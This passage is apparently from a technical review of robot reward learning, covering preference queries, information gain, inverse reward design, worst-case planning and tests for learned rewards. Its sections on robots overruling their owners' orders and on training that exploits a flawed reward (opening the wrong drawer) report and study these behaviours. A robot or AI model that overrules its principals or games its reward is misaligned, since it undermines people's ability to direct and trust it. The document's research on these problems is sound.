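Merker and colleagues first tested ASQ with simulated teachers. These teachers neglected one or two of the coffee task's four features in ten demonstrations, then gave as many as five more demonstrations. The learned reward improved faster when the robot asked about the features it had flagged than when it asked about random ones. When the neglected feature was height above the table, the robot did well before asking anything, probably because paths that served the other three features also tended to stay low.

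### Telling people what the robot is unsure about

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm to carry a mug. They all heard in advance how the arm should handle each of the coffee task's four features. Each person gave new demonstrations under three conditions. In one, the robot asked to see the task. In another, it first carried out the task as it understood it. In the third, it said which feature it was uncertain about and asked the person to focus on that.

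| What the robot did before asking | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 |

The gain from explanations was statistically significant (p < 0.001 against either alternative) but only about 2% of the range between the worst and best test paths. People who watched the robot often misidentified the feature it had got wrong. Even so, five of the twelve participants preferred watching the robot, as many as preferred the explanation, and some of them said it helped to have a specific path to correct.

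The explanation always named the right feature, so the study measures the value of a correct explanation. ASQ would do worse whenever its diagnosis was wrong.

Much of the gain also came from how the robot interpreted the new demonstrations. After naming a feature, it could assume that people had attended to that feature and weight their demonstrations accordingly. Without this weighting, the change after an explanation was −0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions. When the weighting was applied in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183). Merker and colleagues point out that a robot that has explained nothing has no reason to apply this weighting, because it can't know what the person was attending to. This is a fair defence of explanations, but the evidence that they make the demonstrations themselves more informative is weak.

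The explanations made people less consistent about the other features, as one would expect if they were concentrating on the named one. But their average distance from the named object hardly changed, partly because they interpreted the request in two ways. When the robot said it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some people demonstrated a safe working distance and came closer than before, while others stayed as far away as they could. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour.

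The instructions made every feature matter, so nobody who taught the robot was indifferent to the laptop. The study therefore tested only one of the two explanations for a varying distance. Merker and colleagues propose that the robot could first ask one short question about whether an uncertain feature matters, which might make the new demonstrations unnecessary.

### Choosing a question by information gain

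Asking for more demonstrations returns the hardest part of the work to someone who has already struggled with it, while a preference query shifts that work to the robot. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, recommend using both, with demonstrations first. This method, DemPref, is the one that got worse with every answer when one of its features was missing.

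A demonstration gives a robot a lot of rough information at once, while an answer to a two-option question gives it at most one bit. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, if people are Boltzmann-rational, starting with demonstrations yields at least as much information as starting with questions, because the robot can use the demonstrations to choose better questions. In a driving simulation, the robot learned as much from one demonstration and 10 questions as from 30 questions alone.

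To choose a question, the robot calculates how much information it expects from the answer. *Asking Easy Questions* writes this as the difference between two uncertainties:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | w)

H is entropy, which for two answers is 1 bit when they are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew her weights, averaged over the weights it considers possible. A good question is therefore one that the person can answer easily when the robot can't predict her answer.

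An older rule, volume removal, considers only the robot's uncertainty about the person's answer. It gives the highest possible score to a question with two identical trajectories, because the robot can't predict which one the person will pick. That question has zero information gain, because the person's answer can't tell the robot anything useful. In tests with two simulations and a real robot arm, people found questions chosen by information gain easier to answer than those chosen by volume removal (p < 0.005).

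However, the robot calculates information gain from its current belief, which may be wrong. In a simulated arm task where good demonstrations are hard to produce, Bıyık and colleagues found that DemPref learned more slowly after three demonstrations than after one. The extra demonstrations had concentrated the robot's belief around weights further from the true ones.

### Correcting the belief before asking

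*Asking Smarter Questions*, the later paper by Merker and colleagues, uses the diagnosis of neglected features to correct the belief before the first question. The robot summarises what it learned from the demonstrations as a bell curve over the weights. It then treats three groups of features differently:

- **Well taught.** It keeps the belief from the demonstrations.
- **Neglected.** It flattens the belief, so that the demonstrations no longer favour any weight over another.
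- **Irrelevant.** It centres the belief on a weight of zero and keeps it narrow.

After that, it chooses questions by information gain as usual. Most of its uncertainty is now about the neglected features, so most of its questions are about them.

An example with two features shows the difference. An owner cares about the laptop and about her own distance from the coffee, with a weight of 2 on each. While teaching, she kept the cup well away from the laptop but sometimes let it come close to herself. For simplicity, the robot considers only weights of 2 and 0. From her demonstrations it concludes that she probably cares about the laptop (90%) and probably doesn't mind about herself (10%). It can ask about two paths that differ by one unit of distance from the laptop, or two that differ by one unit of distance from her. With β = 1, the calculation is:

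| Belief | Cares about laptop | Cares about herself | Gain from laptop question | Gain from question about her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the demonstrations | 90% | 10% | 0.053 bits | 0.043 bits |
| Corrected | 90% | 50% | 0.053 bits | 0.129 bits |

The correction makes the robot ask about the owner instead of the laptop, which it is already right about. Her answers also leave the robot more confident that she cares. If she picks the path farther from herself four times in a row, the probability that she cares rises from 50% to 91%. If it had started at 10%, the same four answers would have raised it only to 52%.

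Merker and colleagues tested this in two simulated scenes, the coffee table and one in which an arm carried a sharp utensil near a stove, a person and an overhead rack. Each scene had four relevant features and four irrelevant objects. The researchers tried every way of neglecting one or two relevant features, 20 cases in all, and compared the results with the standard method, which keeps the belief from the demonstrations. The corrected belief improved the reward by 13.0% on average after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest improvement, 30.8%, came after four questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to the person and where the utensil was pointing.

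The method was less effective when it aimed questions at the neglected features but kept the misleading belief about them, and when it corrected only the irrelevant features. Using the bell curve without any correction did worse than the standard method, so the bell curve alone can't explain the gain.

The researchers also ran some of the learned behaviour on a real arm carrying a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat. When the demonstrations had neglected either the cat or the stove, the arm using the standard method still took the knife close to it after ten questions. With the corrected belief, the arm kept clear of both.

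### Explanations alongside questions

The robot can also tell people which feature to focus on when they compare two trajectories. It then assumes that their answer depends only on that feature.

Merker and colleagues tested the corrected belief and the explanations, separately and together, with 12 people. In each of the four conditions, participants answered ten questions about each of two tasks, one where the demonstrations had neglected the laptop and one where they had neglected the person. The researchers again assigned the goals, used a simulated teacher for the careless demonstrations, and gave the robot the correct diagnosis. The results therefore show what the method can do when the robot is told exactly what the teaching missed.

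Under these conditions, both the corrected belief and the explanations improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each). Each helped about equally when used alone, and the two together helped more than their separate effects would predict (p = 0.002). People also found the questions easier with an explanation (p = 0.002) and understood their purpose better (p = 0.026), but they did not clearly prefer any of the four conditions (p = 0.231).

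In the simulations, when the demonstrations had neglected one feature, explanations helped for the first few questions, but after that the learned reward got worse. This happened because the method doesn't let the squares of the weights add up to more than 1. Suppose the true weights on the laptop and the person are both 0.7. If the robot asks only about the person, the answers may push that weight up to 0.95, which leaves at most 0.31 for the laptop. The robot would then treat the person as at least three times as important as the laptop. Further answers of this kind can't correct the mistake, because none of them takes the laptop into account.

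One participant noticed the same difficulty and wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the explanation as the neglected feature becomes clearer, but haven't tested when to widen it. A designer could start with a few focused questions and then ask the person to weigh all the features together.

In the simulations, a robot with an uncorrected belief eventually learned less with explanations than without them, but in the study it had learned more with them after ten questions. The simulated people could weigh every feature at once without effort. Real people probably can't, so the simulations may underestimate how much an explanation helps at the start.

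### When the diagnosis is wrong

Both methods depend on the robot sorting the features correctly. If it mistakes a well-taught feature for a neglected one, the later method erases good knowledge. In the two-feature example, the probability that the owner cares about the laptop would drop from 90% to 50%, and she would have to give four agreeing answers to restore it. In the coffee simulations, such mistakes left the robot with a worse reward at the start, until the answers made up for the loss.

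The opposite mistake, taking a neglected feature for a well-taught one, does more damage because the robot keeps a false belief and has little reason to ask about it. In the first row of the two-feature table, for example, the robot is 90% sure that the owner doesn't mind about herself, so it asks about the laptop instead. A designer who is unsure whether a feature was neglected should usually assume it was, even though the robot will then ask a few extra questions. The later method does not revise its diagnosis as answers arrive, although Merker and colleagues call doing so a natural next step.

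### Deciding what is relevant

The third possible mistake is to dismiss a feature that matters. Both methods use a language model to judge whether a feature matters, and its answer works as another prior. The model is told to consider whether a typical human would expect clearly bad results if the robot ignored the feature, and to answer no when in doubt. A bowl was one of the irrelevant objects in the coffee scene, so the robot would probably never ask the owner about the wooden bowl she treasures.

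ASQ removes such features altogether. The later method asks the model ten times about each feature and narrows the belief about the feature's weight around zero, in proportion to the share of answers that call the feature irrelevant. The model could give the same wrong answer about this owner all ten times, but the weight can still move away from zero if her choices give enough evidence.

In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) measured how often a language model misjudges which details of a scene are relevant. They gave GPT-4o instructions for handing over a coffee mug and asked which of 19 numbers describing the scene mattered. When the instruction was clear, such as "Stay away from the laptop", the model selected all the relevant numbers, but about a fifth of its selection was irrelevant. When the instruction was vague, such as "Stay away", nearly half of its selection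 was irrelevant and it missed 9% of the relevant numbers.

These errors did the most harm when the system deleted everything the model had marked as irrelevant. Hwang and colleagues got better results by adding random noise to each of those numbers during training and penalising the reward network if its output changed. The network learns to ignore most of these numbers but can still use one if the demonstrations strongly support it. This suggests it is better to hold doubtful weights near zero, as the later method does, than to remove the features.

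A person can also say what matters to her. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people which features decided their choice between two options. They assume the features a person doesn't mention made no difference, so she would have made the same choice if the two options had swapped values on any of them. For example, if she chooses between two paths and mentions only the laptop, but the paths also differ in height and tilt, the robot can swap the heights, the tilts or both, and so get three extra comparisons from one answer.

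In a study with 36 people who chose mushrooms according to assigned preferences, the robot's rewards were more accurate with this method than with plain comparisons. Describing the important features did not take people significantly longer than just choosing (p = 0.41), whereas comparing the options on every feature did (p = 0.03). But the method assumes that people don't care about the features they don't mention, and someone may not mention a feature because she never looked at it. Peng and colleagues limit the resulting errors by assuming only that the feature was irrelevant to that one comparison.

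### How much effort to ask for

Merker and colleagues compared the workload ratings from their two studies, on a scale from 0 to 100. Both sets come from conditions in which the robot explained what it was unsure about:

| | Preference queries | Demonstrations | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | 0.002 |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 | 0.205 |
| Workload without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | 0.658 |

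Queries clearly save physical effort, which matters most to somebody who can't easily move the arm. There is little sign that they save mental effort. The two studies had different participants, and each rating covered 20 questions in one study and six demonstrations in the other, not counting practice. So the table doesn't show which method takes less effort to teach the robot the same amount.

Waiting for the robot's questions can cancel out some of their benefit. In a study by Bıyık and colleagues, 15 people each taught a robot arm once with five demonstrations and once with a single demonstration and 15 questions. They preferred teaching with questions (p < 0.05) but did not find it significantly easier (p = 0.297). The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, so they spent about 11 minutes waiting.

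To keep the robot from asking too much, the designer can give each question a penalty. *Asking Easy Questions* proves that the robot should stop when the best question's information gain is lower than its penalty. The robot calculates that gain from its current belief, so an error in the belief can make it stop too early. Suppose the penalty is 0.06 bits per question in the two-feature example. With the corrected belief, the robot asks about the owner's distance and stops after four agreeing answers. With the uncorrected belief, both questions have an information gain below 0.06 bits, so the robot asks nothing and continues to believe that she doesn't mind hot coffee close to her.

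An answer can also give a robot information that doesn't help with its current task. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) let a robot interrupt its work with a question only if the answer should improve what it does next by more than a set amount. In a driving simulation, their robot asked fewer questions and scored higher than both a robot that asked at random and one that asked whenever it was uncertain.

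Suppose the arm can take a path worth 2 points if the owner minds about her distance and nothing if she doesn't. A safe alternative is worth 1.2 points either way. At even odds, the first path is worth 1 point on average, so the robot would take the alternative. If it asks and she picks the farther path, the first path's expected value rises to 1.28 and the robot changes its plan. On average, asking improves the result by 0.05 points. If the alternative were worth 1.5 points, the question would be just as informative, but the robot would not ask it because no single answer could change the plan. Two agreeing answers would change it, but Myers and colleagues consider only one question at a time, so their robot would never ask the first.

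## Planning and testing when the learned goal may be wrong

A robot has to act on the goal it has learned, which may be wrong however carefully people taught it. The robot can plan cautiously, follow orders that contradict its own estimate of the goal, and ask about damage it might cause. The designer can also test it for errors that tend to remain after teaching.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

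An engineer who writes a reward by hand may not think of every situation the robot will face. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't expect the robot to meet lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot that takes the reward literally drives into the lava. The paper proposes that the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants in the situations she considered, and infer which true rewards could have led her to write it.

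Their human model applies the Boltzmann-rational formula to the act of writing a reward. If v stands for the weights Alice wrote and w for the true ones, then

P(v | w) ∝ exp(β w·Φ(v))

Here Φ(v) lists the average feature totals of a robot that follows v in the practice environment, meaning the one Alice had in mind. The product w·Φ(v) is the reward that Alice would truly assign to that behaviour. She is therefore most likely to write a reward that works well in the practice environment. Bayes' rule gives

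P(w | v) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·Φ(v)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) adds up exp(β w·Φ(v′)) over every reward v′ that she could have written. An exact calculation would require planning with each of those rewards, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. In one version, the robot pretends that it has watched β demonstrations of the behaviour that v produces, so the more it trusts Alice as a designer, the more demonstrations it imagines. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, makes clear that the robot must already know which rewards the designer was choosing from and how a robot would act on each. An error in that list can mislead it, just as a wrong choice set can when it learns from demonstrations.

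Suppose that reaching the target is worth 10 points, each step costs 1, and β = 1. The practice environment contains dirt and grass but no lava. If Alice's written reward penalises grass, the robot takes six steps on dirt. If it doesn't, the robot takes four steps, two of them on grass. The robot considers whether she truly minds grass, at 2 extra points per step, and whether she truly minds lava:

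| Question | Chance of her written reward if she minds | If she doesn't | Prior that she minds | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass, which she penalised | 0.88 | 0.12 | 50% | 88% |
| Lava, which she left out | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% | 10% |

The grass penalty is informative because it changed the robot's route in practice. A lava penalty would not have changed the route, so the robot learns nothing from its absence, and the probability stays at the prior of 10%.

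### Planning for the worst candidate

The robot now meets lava. The direct route takes four steps and crosses one square of it, while a detour takes eight steps. The two candidate rewards differ only in whether that square costs 20 points:

| Route | Lava is harmless (90%) | Lava costs 20 (10%) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6 | −14 | 4 | −14 |
| Detour | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

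A robot that maximises the average reward still drives through the lava. Planning on the average is the same as planning with the average weights, so the robot's uncertainty has no further effect on its choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot draw a sample of weights from the posterior and choose the trajectory with the best worst case:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of [ min over w of w·Φ(ξ) ]

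Here Φ(ξ) lists the feature totals of trajectory ξ. The robot can also take the minimum separately at every step, which is more cautious because a different set of weights can be the worst one each time. This version was much more reliable in the paper's tests. With a single minimum for the whole trajectory, one set of weights in the sample has to assign pessimistic values to every kind of terrain at once, and a small sample may not contain such a set.

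Worst-case planning also depends on where each feature's zero is set. Suppose a robot arm can carry a cup 1 or 2 units above a table, and the weight on height may be +1 or −1 because its owner may want the cup high or low. The worst-case scores are −1 and −2, so the arm takes the lower path. If an engineer measures height from a shelf 3 units above the table, the same paths have heights of −2 and −1, and the arm takes the higher one. To avoid this, the robot has to compare each option with a reference, such as staying where it is or the typical behaviour in the practice environment. Comparing with typical behaviour worked best in the lava tests, probably because the test maps resembled the practice maps. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists the same choices of reference for cautious planning. Lazzati and Metelli's rule of minimising the largest loss avoids the problem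 because it compares each option with the best one available under the same reward.

#### The lava experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated Alice's robot on grid maps. The practice maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. They counted how often the robot touched lava in four versions of the problem.

In the first version, the robot had a feature for lava. In the second, it had two sensors that always agreed in practice, but on the test maps one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. The cautious robot avoided the lava in both versions, and in the second it headed for a target on which the sensors agreed. A robot that took the written reward literally hit lava far more often.

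The other two versions had no lava feature, only 50 raw measurements of each square. When the written reward was a weighted sum of those measurements, the cautious robot did about as well as before. When the reward instead depended on a classifier that labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, every method did worse. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, and the robot then had little evidence that the label was wrong.

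The researchers drew the written rewards at random in the first two versions and picked them by hand in the other two, so these experiments don't show whether real engineers make the kind of mistakes the method assumes. The method also can't help if none of the robot's hypotheses is close to the true reward.

#### The cost of caution

A robot that plans for the worst case avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, including the giant pot of gold that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention. Suppose visiting a shiny square two steps off the route loses 2 points, but the square has a 90% chance of being worth 20 points and is otherwise worthless. The visit gains 16 points on average, but the robot skips it because the worst case is a loss of 2. A coffee-carrying arm would likewise make a wide detour around every harmless object that was absent during teaching, and might refuse to cross a cluttered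 table. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will have to ask the designer about such cases.

### Following an order that seems wrong

Sometimes the owner gives an unprompted order that contradicts what the robot has learned. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step, decides whether to follow it, and uses it to update its estimate of the reward.

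For example, an arm is 95% sure that its owner cares about her laptop. She orders it to take a path close to the laptop. If she cares, the farther path is better by 1 point. If she doesn't, the near path is better by 1 point because it is quicker. With β = 1, each such order multiplies the odds that she cares by 0.37:

| Orders for the near path | Probability that she cares | Path the robot takes |
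|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | Farther |
| 2 | 72% | Farther |
| 3 | 49% | Near |

The robot treats the first two orders as possible mistakes and obeys the third. Milli and colleagues prove that, if its models are right, a robot that acts on its average estimate of the weights does at least as well, on average, as one that obeys every order. It should obey every order only if the person never errs. With a more erratic person, the robot eventually gains more by using its own judgement but takes longer to learn what she wants.

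If the robot's models are wrong, it can overrule a person who is right. Suppose the owner in the example does care about the laptop, but the farther path brings hot coffee close to her face, and the robot has no feature for distance to people. The robot is then wrong both times it overrules her.

Milli and colleagues simulated robots that had the wrong list of features, in a task with 10 possible actions and a reward that depended on 10 features. A robot that lacked some of these features disobeyed more often than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that simply obeyed. A robot with extra features obeyed more often than it would have with the right list, but still eventually did as well as possible. The researchers conclude that too many features are far better than too few.

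This seems to contradict Tien and colleagues, whose robots got worse with every irrelevant measurement. The difference probably comes from the data. Milli and colleagues drew every feature at random and independently, so the robot could soon learn from the orders which ones didn't matter. In Tien and colleagues' training data, some irrelevant measurements varied together with relevant ones. Irrelevant features are therefore fairly safe only if they vary independently of the relevant ones in the training data.

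An error in β matters less here. It only rescales the weights, so it doesn't change the behavior of a robot that has no prior and uses the weights that best explain the orders. If the robot has a prior, a wrong β makes it overrule that prior too soon or too late.

Such a robot, without a prior, also follows any first order that some set of weights could make best. Milli and colleagues use this to detect missing features:

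1. The robot obeys a fixed number of orders, ten in their simulation.
2. For each one, it checks whether it would have followed that order if it had been the first.
3. If it would have refused more than a few, it concludes that its feature list is wrong and keeps obeying.
4. Otherwise it starts to use its own judgement.

Suppose path B lies exactly halfway between paths A and C on every listed feature. No weighting of those features can make B better than both A and C, so an owner who orders the robot to take B must care about something else. In the simulations, a robot that checked for such orders did better than one that didn't when features were missing, and equally well when none were. The check needs several options, because with only two paths some weights can explain almost any order.

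This evidence suggests that a robot in an ordinary household should obey at first, unless an order is plainly dangerous. A robot that overrules its owner also loses the chance to see what would have happened if it had obeyed.

### Asking about side effects

A robot may understand its task perfectly and still do damage, because its reward leaves out things that have nothing to do with the task. An indoor robot that earns points only for reaching its goal quickly may break a vase on the way. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, have the robot learn a separate penalty for such side effects, and choose both where to ask about them and in which format:

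| Format | What the person does | What the robot concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Accepts or rejects an action | A rejected action is unacceptable |
| Correction | Watches and steps in | An action she lets pass is acceptable. If she steps in, only her replacement is |
| Ranking | Picks the safer of two actions | The other action is unacceptable |
| Demonstration | Shows a safe action | Its own plan is unacceptable wherever it differs |
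| Gaze | Looks at the scene | An action is acceptable if its outcome matches where she looks |

The person can also say how bad an action is when she rejects or corrects it. The robot then repeats four steps until its budget for questions runs out:

1. It groups situations with similar features.
2. It samples situations from every group, taking more from groups where the last feedback contradicted its predictions.
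3. It picks a format that has taught it a lot, that costs the person little effort, and that she is likely to provide. Formats it has seldom tried get a bonus.
4. It trains a classifier on all the feedback to predict whether each action causes no, mild or severe damage, with penalties of 0, 5 and 10.

Anand and Saisubramanian tested this on four simulated tasks, including crossing a city without damaging wet grass and reaching a goal without breaking vases. Across the tasks, their robot's penalties were similar to or lower than those of robots that chose the lowest-effort format, the format people were most likely to give, or random situations. It also did at least as well as the method from *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, which chooses formats by estimating β for each.

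Avoiding damage raised the average cost of finishing the task from 36 to 49 in the city and from 36 to 63 in the room with vases. For a robot that knew every side effect in advance, the cost was 51 in the city and 54 in the room.

Corrections were the most efficient single format, but they require somebody to watch the robot constantly. Combining formats often helped. The robot did better with demonstrations before corrections on a box-pushing task, but with corrections first in the room with vases.

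The method assumes that feedback is immediate and accurate, and that the robot already knows how willing the person is to use each format. Neither assumption is likely to hold in a home. People sometimes don't object to a robot's failures, as in the Yale study, and this robot would record those failures as acceptable. Some formats also produce errors even when the person makes none. For example, if both actions in a ranking question are unsafe, the robot still marks one as acceptable. Anand and Saisubramanian used simulated data, except for some recorded game-playing data, and plan to test their assumptions with real users.

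### Changing one thing at a time

Tests before deployment can expose errors that the robot can't detect itself. In the opening example, the robot avoids the laptop, although its owner only wants coffee kept away from herself. A tester can reveal this mistake by moving the laptop and leaving everything else in place.

A designer can also check a learned reward on pairs of trajectories that differ in a single feature, like those Merker and colleagues use to question people. If the learned reward is the same for a cup 10 cm from the person as for one 40 cm away, the robot has not learned to keep its distance.

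A test should also change things that shouldn't affect what the robot does. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) replaces "pick" with "grab" in an instruction, adds an object far from the target, or changes the brightness of the light. The robot's trajectory should stay nearly the same each time, so the tester can detect an error without knowing the ideal trajectory.

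*RoboInF* (2026) keeps the scene fixed and varies the instruction. Its score is the share of attempts that complete the task minus the share that complete it and meet every requirement. If an arm delivers the cup in 90 of 100 attempts but obeys "keep away from the laptop" in only 60 of those, the score is 30 percentage points, a gap that an ordinary success rate of 90% would not show.

### Testing on new people and new tasks

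A human model calibrated on one group of people may fit them better than it fits anyone else, so a designer should keep some people out of the calibration and test the model on them. The studies described so far often have 12 participants. If one owner in ten teaches in an unusual way, a test with 12 people has a 28% chance of including no such owners. The designer would need 29 people to bring that chance below 5%.

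Testing on familiar data can be misleading. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well 13 AI models could judge whether a robot had succeeded, using 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 77% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing gives 50%. All five models specially trained to detect robot failures did worse than the general models they were built from.

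One of the five had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but about 80% of its original test videos were failures. It labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures in the new test's videos from the same source. Anyone testing a reward should therefore check its accuracy on good and bad behaviour separately.

### Testing with bad behaviour

To find out whether a reward penalises bad behaviour, a designer has to test it on examples of that behaviour. Besides the robot that knocked a lid into a bowl, Tian and colleagues describe one that spilled some nuts outside the plate while pouring them from a cup. Two of the three reward models they tested kept raising this robot's reward.

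To test whether seeing more real failures would help, Tian and colleagues gave one of the models, which asks GPT-5 to judge a video, examples of failures on the same task:

- **Written descriptions** of common failures made no significant difference.
- **Descriptions with videos** improved agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks such as moving objects, but not on subtle ones.
- **Descriptions, videos and a reward for each moment** improved agreement by about 10% even on pouring and tool use.

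The evidence supports collecting failures, but the examples came from tasks for which people had already recorded and judged some failures. An owner with a new task would have none. Tian and colleagues mostly want laboratories and companies to stop discarding records of failures that happen anyway, and they don't ask engineers to cause accidents.

Artificial failures are a cheaper alternative to real ones. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) made them by cutting videos of successful robots short or pairing the videos with a different instruction. They trained models to score videos from 1 to 5. On tasks absent from training, the smaller model's average error was 0.85 points when it was trained with the artificial failures and 1.45 without them. On videos from one familiar source, which contained real failures, the error was about 0.8 either way, so a test on that source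 alone would not have shown the benefit.

The larger model then trained a real arm on two new tasks, with 20 trials of each afterwards:

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| Lee and colleagues' model | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Artificial failures don't seem to fully replace real ones. One of the three models that Tian and colleagues tested had also learned from altered successes. When Navasardyan and colleagues tested Lee and colleagues' larger model, it reached a balanced accuracy of 62%, compared with 67.5% for the general model it came from.

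Better data may not be enough if the camera doesn't show what matters. Tian and colleagues respond that people judge the same videos well without touch or sound. But Navasardyan and colleagues found that no model exceeded 60% accuracy on assembly tasks, where success often depends on whether two parts are touching. Cropping the video to the relevant area raised the best model's overall accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. When the models were unsure, they tended to answer that the robot had succeeded. Newer models have come out since these tests and may do better.

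### When success and failure rise together

A robot can learn bad behavior even from a reward that passes these tests. In simulations, Lee and colleagues found a strong correlation (r = 0.83) between a reward's accuracy and the success of robots trained on it, whereas Tien and colleagues found hardly any. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a reward can be accurate overall and still encourage a particular failure.

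Researchers trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer as the reward. Robometer scored a success above a failure 85% of the time, but above an attempt that opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9. When the simulator rewarded the arm for completing the task instead, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6.

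The reason is in how training changes behaviour. In an idealised version, it multiplies the share of each outcome by exp(k × score), where k sets how strongly training pushes towards high scores, and then rescales the shares to add up to one. With invented scores and starting shares close to those in the experiment, this gives:

| | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
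| Share before training | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| Share with k = 2 | 28% | 21% | 51% |
| Share with k = 10 | 64% | 32% | 5% |

Opening the wrong drawer scores lower than success but much higher than the clumsy failures it replaces. An engineer who watches only the success rate would see steady improvement.

The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. Before training, the arm opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time. In 120 trials for each reward, it did so 24.2% of the time after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the simulator's reward.

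Luo and colleagues used this explanation to design a check that a designer can run before training. The designer has the robot make some attempts, sorts them by outcome, and compares the average score for each outcome. Any kind of failure that scores higher than the outcomes it could replace will probably become more common during training. The check predicted correctly in all nine studies where they applied it. In a block-stacking task, it flagged one of three arrangements as risky. Training raised the rate of stacking the wrong block from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not raise it in the other two.

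They also found a fix, which was to score each attempt again on images in which every object that the instruction didn't name was back in its original place. Moving the wrong drawer then added nothing to the arm's score. With this change, the success rate rose by 14.1 points, and the rate of moving the wrong drawer rose by 1.9 points.

If a trained robot behaves badly, a comparison from Tien and colleagues can help show whether the fault is in the learned reward or in the training. They calculated the learned reward both for a robot trained on it and for one trained on the true reward. In their reaching task, the arm trained on the learned reward spun and scored 45.0, while the arm trained on the true reward reached the target and scored 3.4. The training had worked, so the fault was in the learned reward. If reaching the target had scored higher, the fault would have been in the training,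 which failed to find that behaviour.

### From symptom to likely cause

Several faults can produce the same symptom, so these matches are only a place to start:

| Symptom | Likely cause | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| No listed feature explains a correction well | A missing feature, or a formula that doesn't match what people mean | Ask the person to teach that feature alone |
| The robot gets worse as it receives more answers | A missing feature, whose effects it attributes to others | Compare with a method that needs no feature list |
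| The robot would refuse many of its owner's first orders | A missing feature | Obey, and review the feature list |
| Many consistent answers hardly change its belief | A prior that is too confident, or zero | Widen the prior |
| Trials stay in a region with poor scores | A misleading prior over settings | Reduce the prior's influence or reject it |
| One odd answer reverses what it believes | β is too high | Lower β or allow for random answers |
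| Its choices change with the assumed human model | Too little evidence about how this person errs | Test her on a task with a known goal |
| It ignores something that its owner cares about | A feature that the teaching neglected | Ask about two paths that differ in that feature |
| It ranks new comparisons well but behaves badly | An irrelevant feature that varied together with a relevant one | Vary the two separately |
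| Success and one kind of failure rise together | A reward that scores this failure above others | Compare average scores by outcome |
| It avoids harmless new objects | Worst-case planning without evidence | Ask about the object |
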